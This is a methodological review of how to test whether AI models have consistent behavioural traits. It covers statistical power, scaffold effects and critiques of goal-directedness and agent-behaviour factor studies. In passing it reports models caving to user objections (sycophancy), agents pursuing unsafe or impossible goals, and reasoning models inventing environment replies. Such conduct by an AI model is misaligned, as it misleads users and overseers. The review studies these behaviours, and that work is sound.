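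*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether models keep their relative positions on safety tests when the scaffold and benchmark change. With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, it estimated a reliability of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. This interval is too wide to establish or rule out general differences in safety between models. Even with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the projected reliability is 0.51.

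A near-zero correlation is stronger evidence of no relationship when the measures are reliable and there are many observations. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examined which questions models answer differently when irrelevant text is added to the prompt, and found almost no correlation between models in which questions were affected. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the measures were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22, so unreliability can't explain the near-zero values. A trait study would have fewer observations, because it has to correlate measures across models rather than across questions.

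In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a test of whether models abandon their answers when a user objects. They call a difference absent only if an equivalence test or a Bayes factor supports that. In one model, moving an instruction to another part of the prompt changed the rate of giving in by 0.7 percentage points, and an equivalence test confirmed that the effect was negligible. A 5.7-point difference in another comparison was not significant either, but that alone doesn't show it is negligible.

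### What happens when the assumptions fail

The table assumes that every model does every task, that the models are independent and that every pair of tasks is equally correlated. Few studies meet all three conditions.

If models do different tasks, a model may score high because its tasks call for more checking. Suppose each of the 8 models has its own 4 tasks, and differences between tasks add as much variance as everything else combined. The correlation between two scores of one model then falls from 0.18 to 0.09, and the power falls from 0.29 to about 0.15. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that, when task and model effects are additive, the error in the difference between two models is smallest when they share as many tasks as possible. Scattered missing scores do less harm, but they make the F test only approximate.

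Including related models makes a study effectively smaller than its model count suggests. In an extreme case, the eight models are four pairs of near-identical copies. F is then the same as it would be for four models, but the researcher compares it with the threshold for eight. The false positive rate rises from 5% to about 13%, and the largest correlation still possible after an estimate of zero rises from 0.46 to 0.77. The effect is smaller in practice because real related models are less alike than these copies.

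When some tasks correlate more strongly than others, a significant result may not indicate a general trait. Suppose the 12 tasks are four coding tasks, four web tasks and four travel bookings. Tasks of the same kind correlate at 0.66, and tasks of different kinds don't correlate at all. Each task has three partners of its own kind and eight of other kinds, so the average correlation is 3/11 × 0.66, or 0.18. With 8 models, the F test would be significant about three times in four, even though there is no general trait. A researcher would see this by reporting the average correlations within and between kinds separately.

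The F test also assumes normally distributed scores with equal variances. Mondal and colleagues cite simulations in which unequal variances distorted the test more than non-normal scores did. Counts can have unequal variances because a task that calls for fifty checks will usually have a much larger spread than one that calls for three. Rescaling each task to the same variance helps, though with 8 models the variance estimates are rough. Another safeguard is to shuffle the models' scores within each task a few thousand times and see how often chance produces an F as large as the observed one.

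### A trait, its structure and its cause

The F test needs relatively little data because it estimates only the average correlation between tasks. With 8 models and 12 tasks, it averages the correlations for 66 pairs of tasks, so errors in individual correlations partly cancel. Counting factors needs more data because it depends on the pattern of the individual correlations. A study of 30 behaviours has 435 correlations, and data from 8 models can't give a precise estimate of any of them. A study of 8 models may therefore be enough to show that models differ consistently in how much they check, but it can't show whether checking, planning and caution are one trait or three.

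Testing more models would help to establish how scores on different tasks are related, but not why. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a set of cognitive tasks from psychology and found two dimensions. The larger one explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. That dimension could be a general ability that grows with size, or a set of separate abilities that all grow with size. Testing more models on the same tasks would give a more precise estimate of the correlation, but it wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Training a model to change one behaviour and then measuring the others could distinguish between them.

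### Finding a trait that is not there

False positives most often come from choosing measures with the same data used to confirm them. Suppose a researcher records 50 unrelated behaviours in 8 models on 4 tasks, and none reflects a trait. At the 5% level, two or three will pass the F test on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Any behaviour that passes will have an average correlation between tasks of at least 0.27 in these data. Its reliability, calculated from the same scores, will then look encouraging because the behaviour was selected for that correlation. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis.

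Repeating the runs can show that agreement between tasks came from run noise. But a model may also happen to have high model-by-task effects on several of the tasks. These effects recur on every run, so only new tasks can reveal the coincidence, and the second half of the runs in Contreras's study could not. Zhao and colleagues went further by repeating their whole procedure, including the choice of behaviours, with each of 12 tasks left out in turn. The models stayed the same, so the check is better evidence about other tasks than about other models.

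Using the same data to select behaviours and to test a hypothesis about them is not always wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that the common rule against using data twice is too broad, and quotes a narrower version, in which the problem arises when the selection and the test result are not independent under the null hypothesis. Dropping a behaviour because its logs are incomplete is usually harmless, but dropping it because it correlates poorly across tasks is a problem if the cross-task correlation is the finding.

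Errors that several tasks share can also make a model appear to have a trait it doesn't have. In a multiple-choice experiment, Gupta and colleagues added their own instruction to answer with a letter only, either in the user's objection or in the original question. On the same 36 questions, one model gave in to the objection 19.0 percentage points more often when the instruction was in the question, and another gave in 7.8 points less often. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, so position may not be the only cause. A benchmark that uses one template throughout would give each model the same advantage or handicap on every question, which would look like a consistent disposition.

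Larger studies are more vulnerable to this problem, because they detect small errors as easily as small traits. Suppose there is no trait, but a scaffold, template or judge that all the tasks share accounts for 5% of the variance. A study of 8 models and 12 tasks would report a significant model effect about 26% of the time, and with 80 models this would rise to about 90%. Varying the scaffold, template and judge across tasks turns much of this shared error into ordinary noise, which averages out.

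Overlapping measures create a similar problem when researchers look for factors. If every step of a run counts as reading, editing or testing, the three shares must add up to 100%, so a model that does more of one must do less of the others. Three shares with equal variances correlate at −0.5 on average from this constraint alone. Ratios with a common denominator tend to correlate positively instead. Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity produces a correlation of about 0.5 if all three vary equally relative to their means. Checks per step and messages per step could therefore form a "factor" that only reflects how many steps a model takes.

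Correlating checks on one task with messages on another removes the overlap that comes from measuring both in the same run. It doesn't remove the effect of some models generally taking more steps than others, so the researcher should also repeat the analysis with raw counts or adjust for the number of steps.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher can do 600 runs. With 8 models and 4 tasks, that allows about 19 runs of each model on each task, which raises the reliability of each task score from 0.6 with a single run to 0.97. The power to detect the trait rises from 0.29 to only about 0.50, and unlimited runs would bring it to 0.51. Adding tasks and models increases power more, with fewer runs. With one run of each model on each task, a study of 8 models and 12 tasks has a power of 0.77 and takes 96 runs. A study of 25 models and 12 tasks has a power of 0.99 and takes 300 runs,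 which leaves another 300 to repeat it in a second scaffold.

A study with only one scaffold cannot separate a model's disposition from its reaction to that scaffold, however many tasks, models or runs it includes. Hardy and colleagues estimated how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the values ranged from 0.15 for tasks on live websites to 0.85 for reproducing scientific papers. For a claim about models, the number of scaffolds should therefore be decided first, with a minimum of two and every model run in both.

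Scaffolds matter less in some settings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, Bulut attributed 88% of the variance in ability to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the particular pairing of the two. More than half of the 55 models appeared in several scaffolds, so this estimate is better supported than most. A third or fourth scaffold would add little there. These figures are for ability, so a study of caution needs its own pilot, with a few models in two scaffolds. If the claim concerns one finished product, a single scaffold is enough.

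Adding tasks is the next priority. With about a hundred scores, testing 8 models on 12 tasks gives a power of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for 25 models on 4 tasks. Adding tasks, unlike adding models, also makes each model's average more reliable. The gain depends on the tasks coming from different environments. When a realistic task takes weeks to build, it may be quicker to take a few tasks from each of several existing benchmarks.

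Once a study has about a dozen varied tasks, the remaining budget is better spent on more models, preferably from developers not yet in the study. Eight models may be enough to detect a trait, but measuring its strength takes more. Mondal and colleagues calculate that estimating a reliability of about 0.9 to within 0.05 either way takes 43 subjects with three measurements each, or 37 with four. A study of how many factors there are should add models before tasks, because factor recovery fell sharply below about 20 subjects even in Preacher and MacCallum's favourable simulations. A buyer choosing between three particular models needs to test only those three.

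Repeated runs come last. When the models are fixed, the number of runs per task that gives the most precise averages for the money is

runs = √((run noise / model-by-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of one run by every model))

In the worked example, run noise makes up 0.40 of the variance in a score and the model-by-task effect 0.42, so their ratio is close to 1. One run per task is best if a new task costs no more than running all the models on it once, and two runs are best if it costs four times as much. For measuring a single model's success at coding, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeat runs become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per problem are best only when it costs about 88 times as much.

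Even when one run per task gives the most precise result, some tasks need a second run, because a study without repeats can't separate run noise from the model-by-task effect. In the same coding study, two or three runs on half of the problems were enough to estimate the noise roughly. A study can also choose repeats where they help most. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided 1,100 outputs per model between new tasks and selected repeats, and its confidence intervals for coding success were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling. Rare behaviour is the main exception to adding runs last, because a model that deletes files in 1% of runs will usually delete none in a dozen runs.

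## Checking a small study: goal-directedness in eight models

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on four tasks and concluded that goal-directedness is a property of the model that depends only partly on the task. Their main evidence is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. A trait should produce such agreement, but the tasks overlap so much that the rankings could be this similar without one.

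### Measuring unused ability

They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A model that fails because it can't add may still be fully goal-directed, while a model that could do better but stops early is not. The score compares three average results:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result)

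A score of 1 means the model used all its relevant ability, and 0 means it did no better than random actions. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model could do.

In one task, a model must build the tallest two-block tower it can from three blocks. Random choices give towers of 15 centimetres on average, and perfect choices give 16.25. Suppose a model estimates heights well enough to average 16.2 centimetres, but its towers average only 15.9. Its goal-directedness is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75, because it gained 0.9 centimetres over random choice when it could have gained 1.2.

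To find how well each model would do if it used its full capability, Everitt and colleagues gave it the parts of a task separately and recorded its mistakes. For the two-block tower, they simulated a builder that estimates each block's height by taking the true height and adding an error drawn from the model's results when it only had to estimate one block's height. The builder then stacks the two blocks with the largest estimates. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

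| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks used to estimate its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two nearly equal towers, on paper | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers | Listing, evaluating, choosing, building |
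| Combined | Measure the blocks, divide them and build the towers | All five |

When a model had to build two towers, the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones. It also inserted irrelevant Wikipedia text into a fifth of its replies.

Three of the models came from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku). All are now several generations old. The researchers also tried reasoning models but excluded them because they often invented the environment's replies.

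Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three blocks, 30 with four and 30 with five, for a total of 810 runs per model and 6,480 overall, before exclusions. The researchers calculated 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the runs at random within each block count and recalculates the score. The intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, and all four tasks involve stacking blocks.

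### How much agreement is enough

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. For each model, add up its ranks on the m tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With n models and no ties,

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

W is 1 when every task ranks the models in the same order and 0 when all the models have the same rank total. With eight models and four tasks, W is S / 672. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks is (m × W − 1) / (m − 1), where m is the number of tasks, so here it is (4W − 1) / 3.

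If the rankings were unrelated, m × (n − 1) × W would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For this study that quantity is 28W, and the 5% threshold is 14.07, so W must exceed about 0.50. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.34. The invented ranks below have a W of 0.51, just above the threshold.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total |
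|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 19 |
| F | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 23 |
| G | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 28 |

Rankings can agree significantly and still differ a lot between tasks. Model E, for example, is first on one task and seventh on another. The threshold for significance is also slightly too strict. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, found that the chi-squared version of the test was too conservative, while a version that shuffles the ranks had the right error rate and more power. For this design, an F approximation gives a threshold of about 0.46, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28.

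Everitt and colleagues report no rank correlation or test of agreement. They show the scores in a bar chart without a table of values, so readers can't calculate W exactly. A W below the threshold would not have refuted their claim, because a study this size would miss a cross-task correlation of 0.3 about half the time, even with unlimited runs.

### Agreement built into the tasks

The test for W assumes that the four rankings would be unrelated if there were no underlying trait. This assumption fails here because Plan and Execute contains all of Cognitive Effort, and the Combined task contains elements of the other three.

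Suppose models have three unrelated habits: how carefully they measure, how thoroughly they compare arrangements, and how persistently they build. Suppose also that each task's score is the equally weighted average of the habits it uses, with no noise. Then Information Gathering and Cognitive Effort don't correlate, but Cognitive Effort correlates with Plan and Execute at 0.71, and Plan and Execute correlates with the Combined task at 0.82. The average correlation over all six pairs of tasks is about 0.45, well above the 0.34 needed for significance. Three unrelated habits could therefore easily produce a significant result without any general trait.

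Calculating several tasks' scores from the same subtask results adds to the overlap. In the tower example, suppose the height-estimation runs went badly by chance, and the estimate of what the model could average fell from 16.2 centimetres to 16.0. Its goal-directedness would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. The same error would also raise its score on the Combined task, so the two tasks would seem to agree. Using separate subtask runs for each task would make these chance errors independent, but it wouldn't help if a model misread the subtask's instructions every time.

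Results on a single subtask can affect more than one score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, which lowered their goal-directedness on that task. The Combined score also uses these building results, so they lower it too.

The prompts for Cognitive Effort, Plan and Execute, and the Combined task also share a sentence suggesting that the model's first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best. The researchers added it because none of the models realised this without prompting. A model that responds especially well to that sentence will do better on all three tasks.

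Only two pairs of tasks share no subtasks: Information Gathering with Cognitive Effort, and Information Gathering with Plan and Execute. These pairs provide the best evidence for a general trait. But with only eight models, the rank correlation for a single pair must reach about 0.64 to be significant, even in a one-sided test for positive agreement.

### Choices that affect the order

All the charts order the models from left to right by their Cognitive Effort scores, with the other tasks breaking ties. This sorting creates some of the visible trend. Suppose four of the eight models tied at the top and their scores on a second task determined their order. Even if the second task's scores were random, their average rank correlation with the display order would be 0.21. Several models did reach full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort, so ties or near-ties at the top are likely.

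The researchers also dropped a model from any task it had misunderstood. This is reasonable, since a score on a misunderstood task is weak evidence about effort. But it removes some of the results least likely to fit the pattern, such as a model doing well on one task and terribly on another, and it shrinks the sample. If only six models had scores on all four tasks, W would have to exceed 0.55 to be statistically significant.

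Individual runs were also excluded if they went on too long, usually past about 100 steps, which happened mostly with smaller models. In some of those runs, the model was probably stuck in a loop, but a model that persisted in measuring or rebuilding could hit the same limit.

Two further measures support the claim. One is how many readings a model takes to estimate a single block's height, since each extra reading improves the estimate by less than the one before. The median number of readings follows the order of the models, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean follows that order much less clearly.

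Everitt and colleagues prefer the median because weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the measuring command. If a model takes three readings in each of 29 runs and 90 in the thirtieth, its median is 3 and its mean is 5.9, so the median is probably the better summary. Still, a result that depends on this choice is weaker than one that appears with both the median and the mean. In the result's favour, the overlap in scoring doesn't create this agreement, because models that take more readings should make smaller errors, which raises their estimated capability and lowers their goal-directedness scores.

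The other measure is whether a model rebuilds a fallen tower. The model tries to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model can stop or start again. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro started again after a collapse at 11 blocks and finished the tower. The results match the order of the models except for the three Gemini models among the eight. The message after a collapse mentions strong winds that make building very difficult and offers the option of stopping, so a model may stop because it interprets the message as a suggestion to do so.

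### Effort or ability

Even if the tasks agreed perfectly, we wouldn't know what they were all measuring. Everitt and colleagues argue that it isn't ability, since their charts of the models' mistakes on tasks and subtasks show little trend. This is weak evidence with only eight models, because even an observed correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

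Combining skills may also be a separate ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes agents that make most tool calls correctly but still fail the task. A model with this weakness would get a low goal-directedness score even if it were fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right overall approach, such as measuring first and then comparing arrangements.

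They also led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation can't fully explain the drop. But the models also no longer had to work out what to do next, so the improvement could come from easier coordination as well as from greater effort.

An experiment with prompts suggests that effort affects performance. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the Information Gathering task, its performance improved somewhat, and when they told it that its answer didn't matter, its performance fell. Ability alone can't easily explain why a remark about effort would change the result. But the experiment covered only one model on one task, and it also shows that the measured level of goal-directedness depends on the prompt.

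The scores also make the best models hard to tell apart. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, calls the measure mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. The design helps explain this because, by a rough calculation, an agent that reads each block once and stacks the two highest readings gets more than four fifths of the possible gain over random choice. Taking sixteen readings per block could add less than a fifth, so even large differences in how carefully models measure have little effect on the score. A much lower score on Information Gathering would require some other mistake, such as leaving a block unmeasured.

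Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption that goal-directedness is intrinsic to a model as "partially verified", and write that establishing it would ideally take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. The number of domains probably matters more than the number of tasks.

### One agent in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in more depth. The model was given a text grid of walls and open squares and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The main test had 3,000 runs, ten on each of 300 grids.

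The researchers knew the best moves for every grid, so they could calculate how often the agent chose one. It chose them less often in larger and more crowded grids. They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. Performance didn't change significantly in any of these comparisons. They didn't run an equivalence test, but with 300 pairs of grids and effect sizes of at most about 0.11, the agent is unlikely to be very sensitive to the layout.

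Irrelevant objects had more influence. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs there, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key, but a gap this small could be chance.

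Arghal and colleagues also tried to distinguish a lack of goal-directedness from a mistaken belief. They trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, then checked the agent's moves against that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid.

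This is suggestive, but with only four possible moves, some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the reconstructed map at every grid size. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal.

A study of one agent, however thorough, can't show a trait in the sense used here, because every other model might ignore rotations and drift towards useless keys just as often. This attraction to keys could become a trait measure if researchers tested many models and found that the models most drawn to keys also chase irrelevant objects in other kinds of task.

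Arghal and colleagues tested a more powerful model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, only informally, in grids where most squares were hidden. Like GPT-OSS-20B, it retraced its steps unnecessarily and walked towards known dead ends. They left these grids for later work because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

### Newer models and other meanings

Nobody seems to have published a replication of either study on the leading models of 2026. Some later work uses similar terms but measures different things. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to rate their motivation before and after a task and compares the ratings with their choices, effort and performance. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measures "blind" goal-directedness, the tendency of agents that operate a computer to pursue a goal even when it is unsafe or impossible.

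In that study, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of blind goal-directedness, at 63% and 66%, while GPT-5 and several others were above 84%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same developer, was among the most goal-directed in the block tasks. A model can use all its ability on a sensible task and still stop when a task becomes dangerous, so the two results don't conflict, but the newer study can't serve as a replication of the older one either.

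A direct replication would need harder tasks, since current models would probably score close to 1 with five blocks. It would also need at least a few tasks that share no subtasks, environment or instructions. With eight new models and four such tasks, a W above 0.50 would be evidence of a consistent order of models across tasks, unlike the same value from the original four tasks.

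## Checking a large study: six behavioural factors in 80 models

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 records of agent runs that other researchers had published. They put the records into one format, looked for behaviours that distinguish models on many kinds of task, and summarised these behaviours in six factors. The data are evidence of lasting differences in how models organise and describe their work. But planfulness, the factor that sounds closest to goal-directedness, mostly reflects how often a model's text seems to state a plan.

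### From 345,667 runs to 27,803

The records come from 21 public sources and cover 12 types of task, including software engineering, web browsing, office work and customer dialogue. Zhao and colleagues removed runs by models outside their target list, records that gave only a result, and runs with fewer than five steps. They also dropped 49 of the 129 remaining models because those models had enough runs on only one type of task. That left 179,747 runs by 80 models in 50 scaffolds.

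They then kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and scaffold, which reduced the total to 27,803. The cap prevents a few heavily tested models from dominating the data. GAIA, for example, supplied 65,915 of the original runs but only 90 of the final ones.

The sample is less varied than the 12 task types suggest. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which appears as two separate sources, supplies 51% of the final runs and contributes to six of the task types. Its security and machine-learning tasks differ in subject, but agents do both by typing commands into a terminal. The data also have large gaps, covering 960 of the 48,000 conceivable combinations of model, task type and scaffold.

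The sample balances successful and failed runs where possible, and this balancing can distort a model's average behaviour. For example, a model might succeed 90% of the time and state a plan in 40% of steps when it succeeds and 60% when it fails. It would usually state a plan in 42% of steps, but a balanced sample would put the rate at 50%.

### Labels, word counts and adjustment

To measure actions, Zhao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 947,383 steps. It chose up to three short quotes from each step and gave each quote one of ten labels, such as planning, reasoning, executing or evaluating. The labels come from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where "planning" means deciding what to do next and "reasoning" means working out something new from information the agent already has. Zhao and colleagues used the labels to calculate 211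 features of each run, including how common each label is, which labels follow which, and whether they come early or late.

Another 107 features describe the agent's language. A program called LIWC-22 counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty, after a cleaning step removes code and file paths.

The scaffold can strongly affect such counts. Gao and colleagues compared two agents that repair software, and "executing" made up 29.5% of the labels for one and 17.3% for the other, though the tasks and models may have differed too. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how much each task type and scaffold raises or lowers a feature on average, and subtracted those effects. Suppose planning makes up 18% of the labels in a run, and on average the scaffold raises that share by 6 points and the task type lowers it by 2. The adjusted share is 18 − 6 + 2, or 14%. This doesn't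 correct for a scaffold affecting some models differently from others.

### One feature through three filters

The share of planning labels shows how the filters work.

The stability filter is a repeat test. For every model and task type with at least five runs, Zhao and colleagues split the runs into random halves, averaged the feature in each half and correlated the two sets of averages. The corrected correlation for the planning share was 0.96, well above the minimum of 0.7. Like any repeat test, the filter can't separate a trait from a model-by-task effect.

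The consistency filter addresses that problem. For each pair of task types, the researchers correlated the models' averages on one with their averages on the other, then took the mean over all pairs. The planning share scored 0.52, above the minimum of 0.3. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a model's overall average would have a reliability of 0.68 with two task types, the fewest allowed, and 0.93 with all 12. One weakness is that a pair of task types needs only four models in common to be included, and such a pair counts as much as one with forty.

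The last filter is the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance between single runs that comes from differences between models. The filter required at least 0.10, and the planning share had 0.24. Comparable figures for people are not much higher than that minimum. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* cites two studies of students' Big Five traits across situations, in which differences between people accounted for about 12% and 20% of the variance. Leaving out the average effect of each situation, as Zhao and colleagues do for tasks, raises these figures to about 14% and 23%. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from ratings rather than counts of actions.

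Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first filter, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. Language features passed all three much more often (48 of 107) than action features (31 of 211).

### The six factors

Zhao and colleagues analysed the 31 action features and the 48 language features separately. Parallel analysis supported two factors for actions, which explain 78% of the variance in those features, and four for language, which explain 71%.

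| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful (actions) | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate (actions) | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative (language) | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
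| Responsible (language) | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic (language) | Narrates its own checking, with remarks like "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist (language) | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "all" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

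The names can mislead. A talkative model doesn't necessarily write more, and a responsible one isn't necessarily more trustworthy.

Planfulness also has a narrower meaning than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues compare three models on a task in which some software won't build because the compiler is missing. After a setback, a planful model writes what it will do next, does it, checks the result and states another plan. GPT-5.1 has the lowest planfulness score of any model, although on this task it did plan once at the start, then ran long batches of commands.

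### One label counted many ways

Of the 31 action features, 20 use the planning label, the reasoning label or both. Six of them record how often a planning step follows a step with a given label, including planning itself. If one model states plans in a random 60% of its steps and another in a random 20%, all six features will be about 0.6 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. The six features would correlate almost perfectly across such models, and factor analysis would find a strong factor, even though the models differed only in how often they stated a plan.

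Other features overlap as well. The share of planning labels in a whole run is close to the average of the shares in its early, middle and late thirds, and all four shares are among the 31 features. The measures of variety also partly depend on planning, because a step that both plans and executes contains more kinds of behaviour than one that only executes.

The 78% of variance explained is therefore weak evidence that anything deeper than the frequency of two labels connects these features. But the overlap doesn't undermine the evidence that models differ, because the planning share alone has a consistency of 0.52, which doesn't depend on the factor analysis.

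### Does the label mean planning?

To check GPT-OSS-120B's labels, one person independently labelled 56 steps from eight runs. Across all ten labels, the kappa for agreement on which labels each step contained was 0.30. For planning, kappa was 0.22, with an interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.51 if the steps are independent.

GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 steps as planning and the person labelled 11. The kappa implies that they agreed on 7 steps, so the person confirmed only about a third of the model's planning labels. For reasoning, the person confirmed 4 of 18. The two features most closely tied to planfulness are how often planning follows evaluation and how often it follows reflection. The person and the model never both labelled the same step as evaluation, or the same step as reflection, although both labels were rare in the sample.

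A defender of the study can reply that labelling errors do little harm if they affect all models equally. In the checked steps, GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 64% of the steps where the person did and in 33% of the others. If those rates held for every model, one that truly plans in 60% of its steps would score about 52%, and one that plans in 20% would score about 39%. The gap would shrink, but the order would stay the same. With about 12,000 steps per model on average, random errors would hardly matter. All 79 features also have split-half reliabilities of at least 0.85.

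The reply fails if the errors depend on a model's style. Suppose the model that plans in 20% of its steps often writes phrases like "let me check", and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly labels these as plans in half of the remaining steps. Its score would be about 53%, slightly higher than the score of the model that plans three times as often. This error would recur on every task, so it would pass all three filters and raise the split-half reliability.

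Stronger models seem to apply the labels better. Gao and colleagues gave three of them 36 quotes, and their agreement with a person (kappa) ranged from 0.66 to 0.79, compared with 0.81 between two people on another 90 quotes. But these models were given the quotes, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had to choose its own. Gao and colleagues also found that the three models ranked the ten labels by frequency in nearly the same order. However, agreeing on what one agent does most is easier than agreeing on which of several agents plans more. Having people label a few hundred steps from models at both ends of the planfulness scale would show whether the error rates differ.

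Missing text could also bias the scores. Zhao and colleagues include a model's reasoning when the records contain it, but OpenAI doesn't release the raw reasoning of models such as o3 and GPT-5.1, so any plans those models made there would be missing from the records. This can't fully explain OpenAI's low scores, because GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, also scores low (−1.10), while GPT-5.6 Sol scores above average (0.86).

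The language features don't depend on the judgement of an annotating model. The frequency of "we" and related words has a stability of 0.99, a consistency of 0.71 and an intraclass correlation of 0.49. These figures are some of the study's best evidence that models differ in a lasting way, though they concern a habit of speech.

### Selection and the twelve rechecks

Zhao and colleagues chose features for their consistency and then analysed them in the same data. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, since an average correlation of 0.3 would almost never arise by chance in a full grid of 80 models and 12 task types. But it may explain some marginal cases. Six action features passed with consistencies between 0.30 and 0.33, and a few of these would probably fail in new data.

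Feature selection has a larger effect on what the factors represent. The filters removed 180 of the 211 action features, many because they varied too much by task or too little between models. The study therefore shows that some behaviours are consistent across tasks, but not that agent behaviour is consistent in general.

Each of the 12 rechecks left out one task type. Both action factors reappeared every time with a congruence of at least 0.97, and 18 of the 31 action features passed the filters in all 12 rechecks. The language factors were less stable. Their number varied from three to six, and the congruence of the absolutist factor fell to 0.61 when software engineering was left out.

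Some of these rechecks were easy to pass. Leaving out tasks that use a graphical interface removes only 180 of the 27,803 runs, so the results could hardly change. Leaving out software engineering is a harder test because it removes nearly a fifth of the runs, and the action factors still had congruences of 0.99 and 0.98. But the overlap between features would help the factors reappear in almost any data. Congruence can also be high between different factors, such as planful and deliberate, which have a congruence of about 0.79 with each other. A better test would leave out Terminal-Bench, or choose the features using eleven task types and check how well they rank models on the twelfth.

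### Developers stayed in

Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time. This matters because the developer accounts for about 51% of the variance in planfulness among the 78 models in their published table, compared with the 13% expected by chance. OpenAI has the largest influence, with 15 of its 18 models below average. The scores imply a correlation of about 0.48 between models from the same developer, close to the 0.5 assumed earlier when estimating the effective number of models.

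A trait that comes from a developer's methods is still a trait, but someone choosing between two models from one company needs to know whether planfulness distinguishes those two. If half of the general variance in the planning share lies between developers, and none of the task-specific variance does, the consistency within one developer would be about 0.35 instead of 0.52. The trait would still be useful at that level, but measuring it well would take more tasks.

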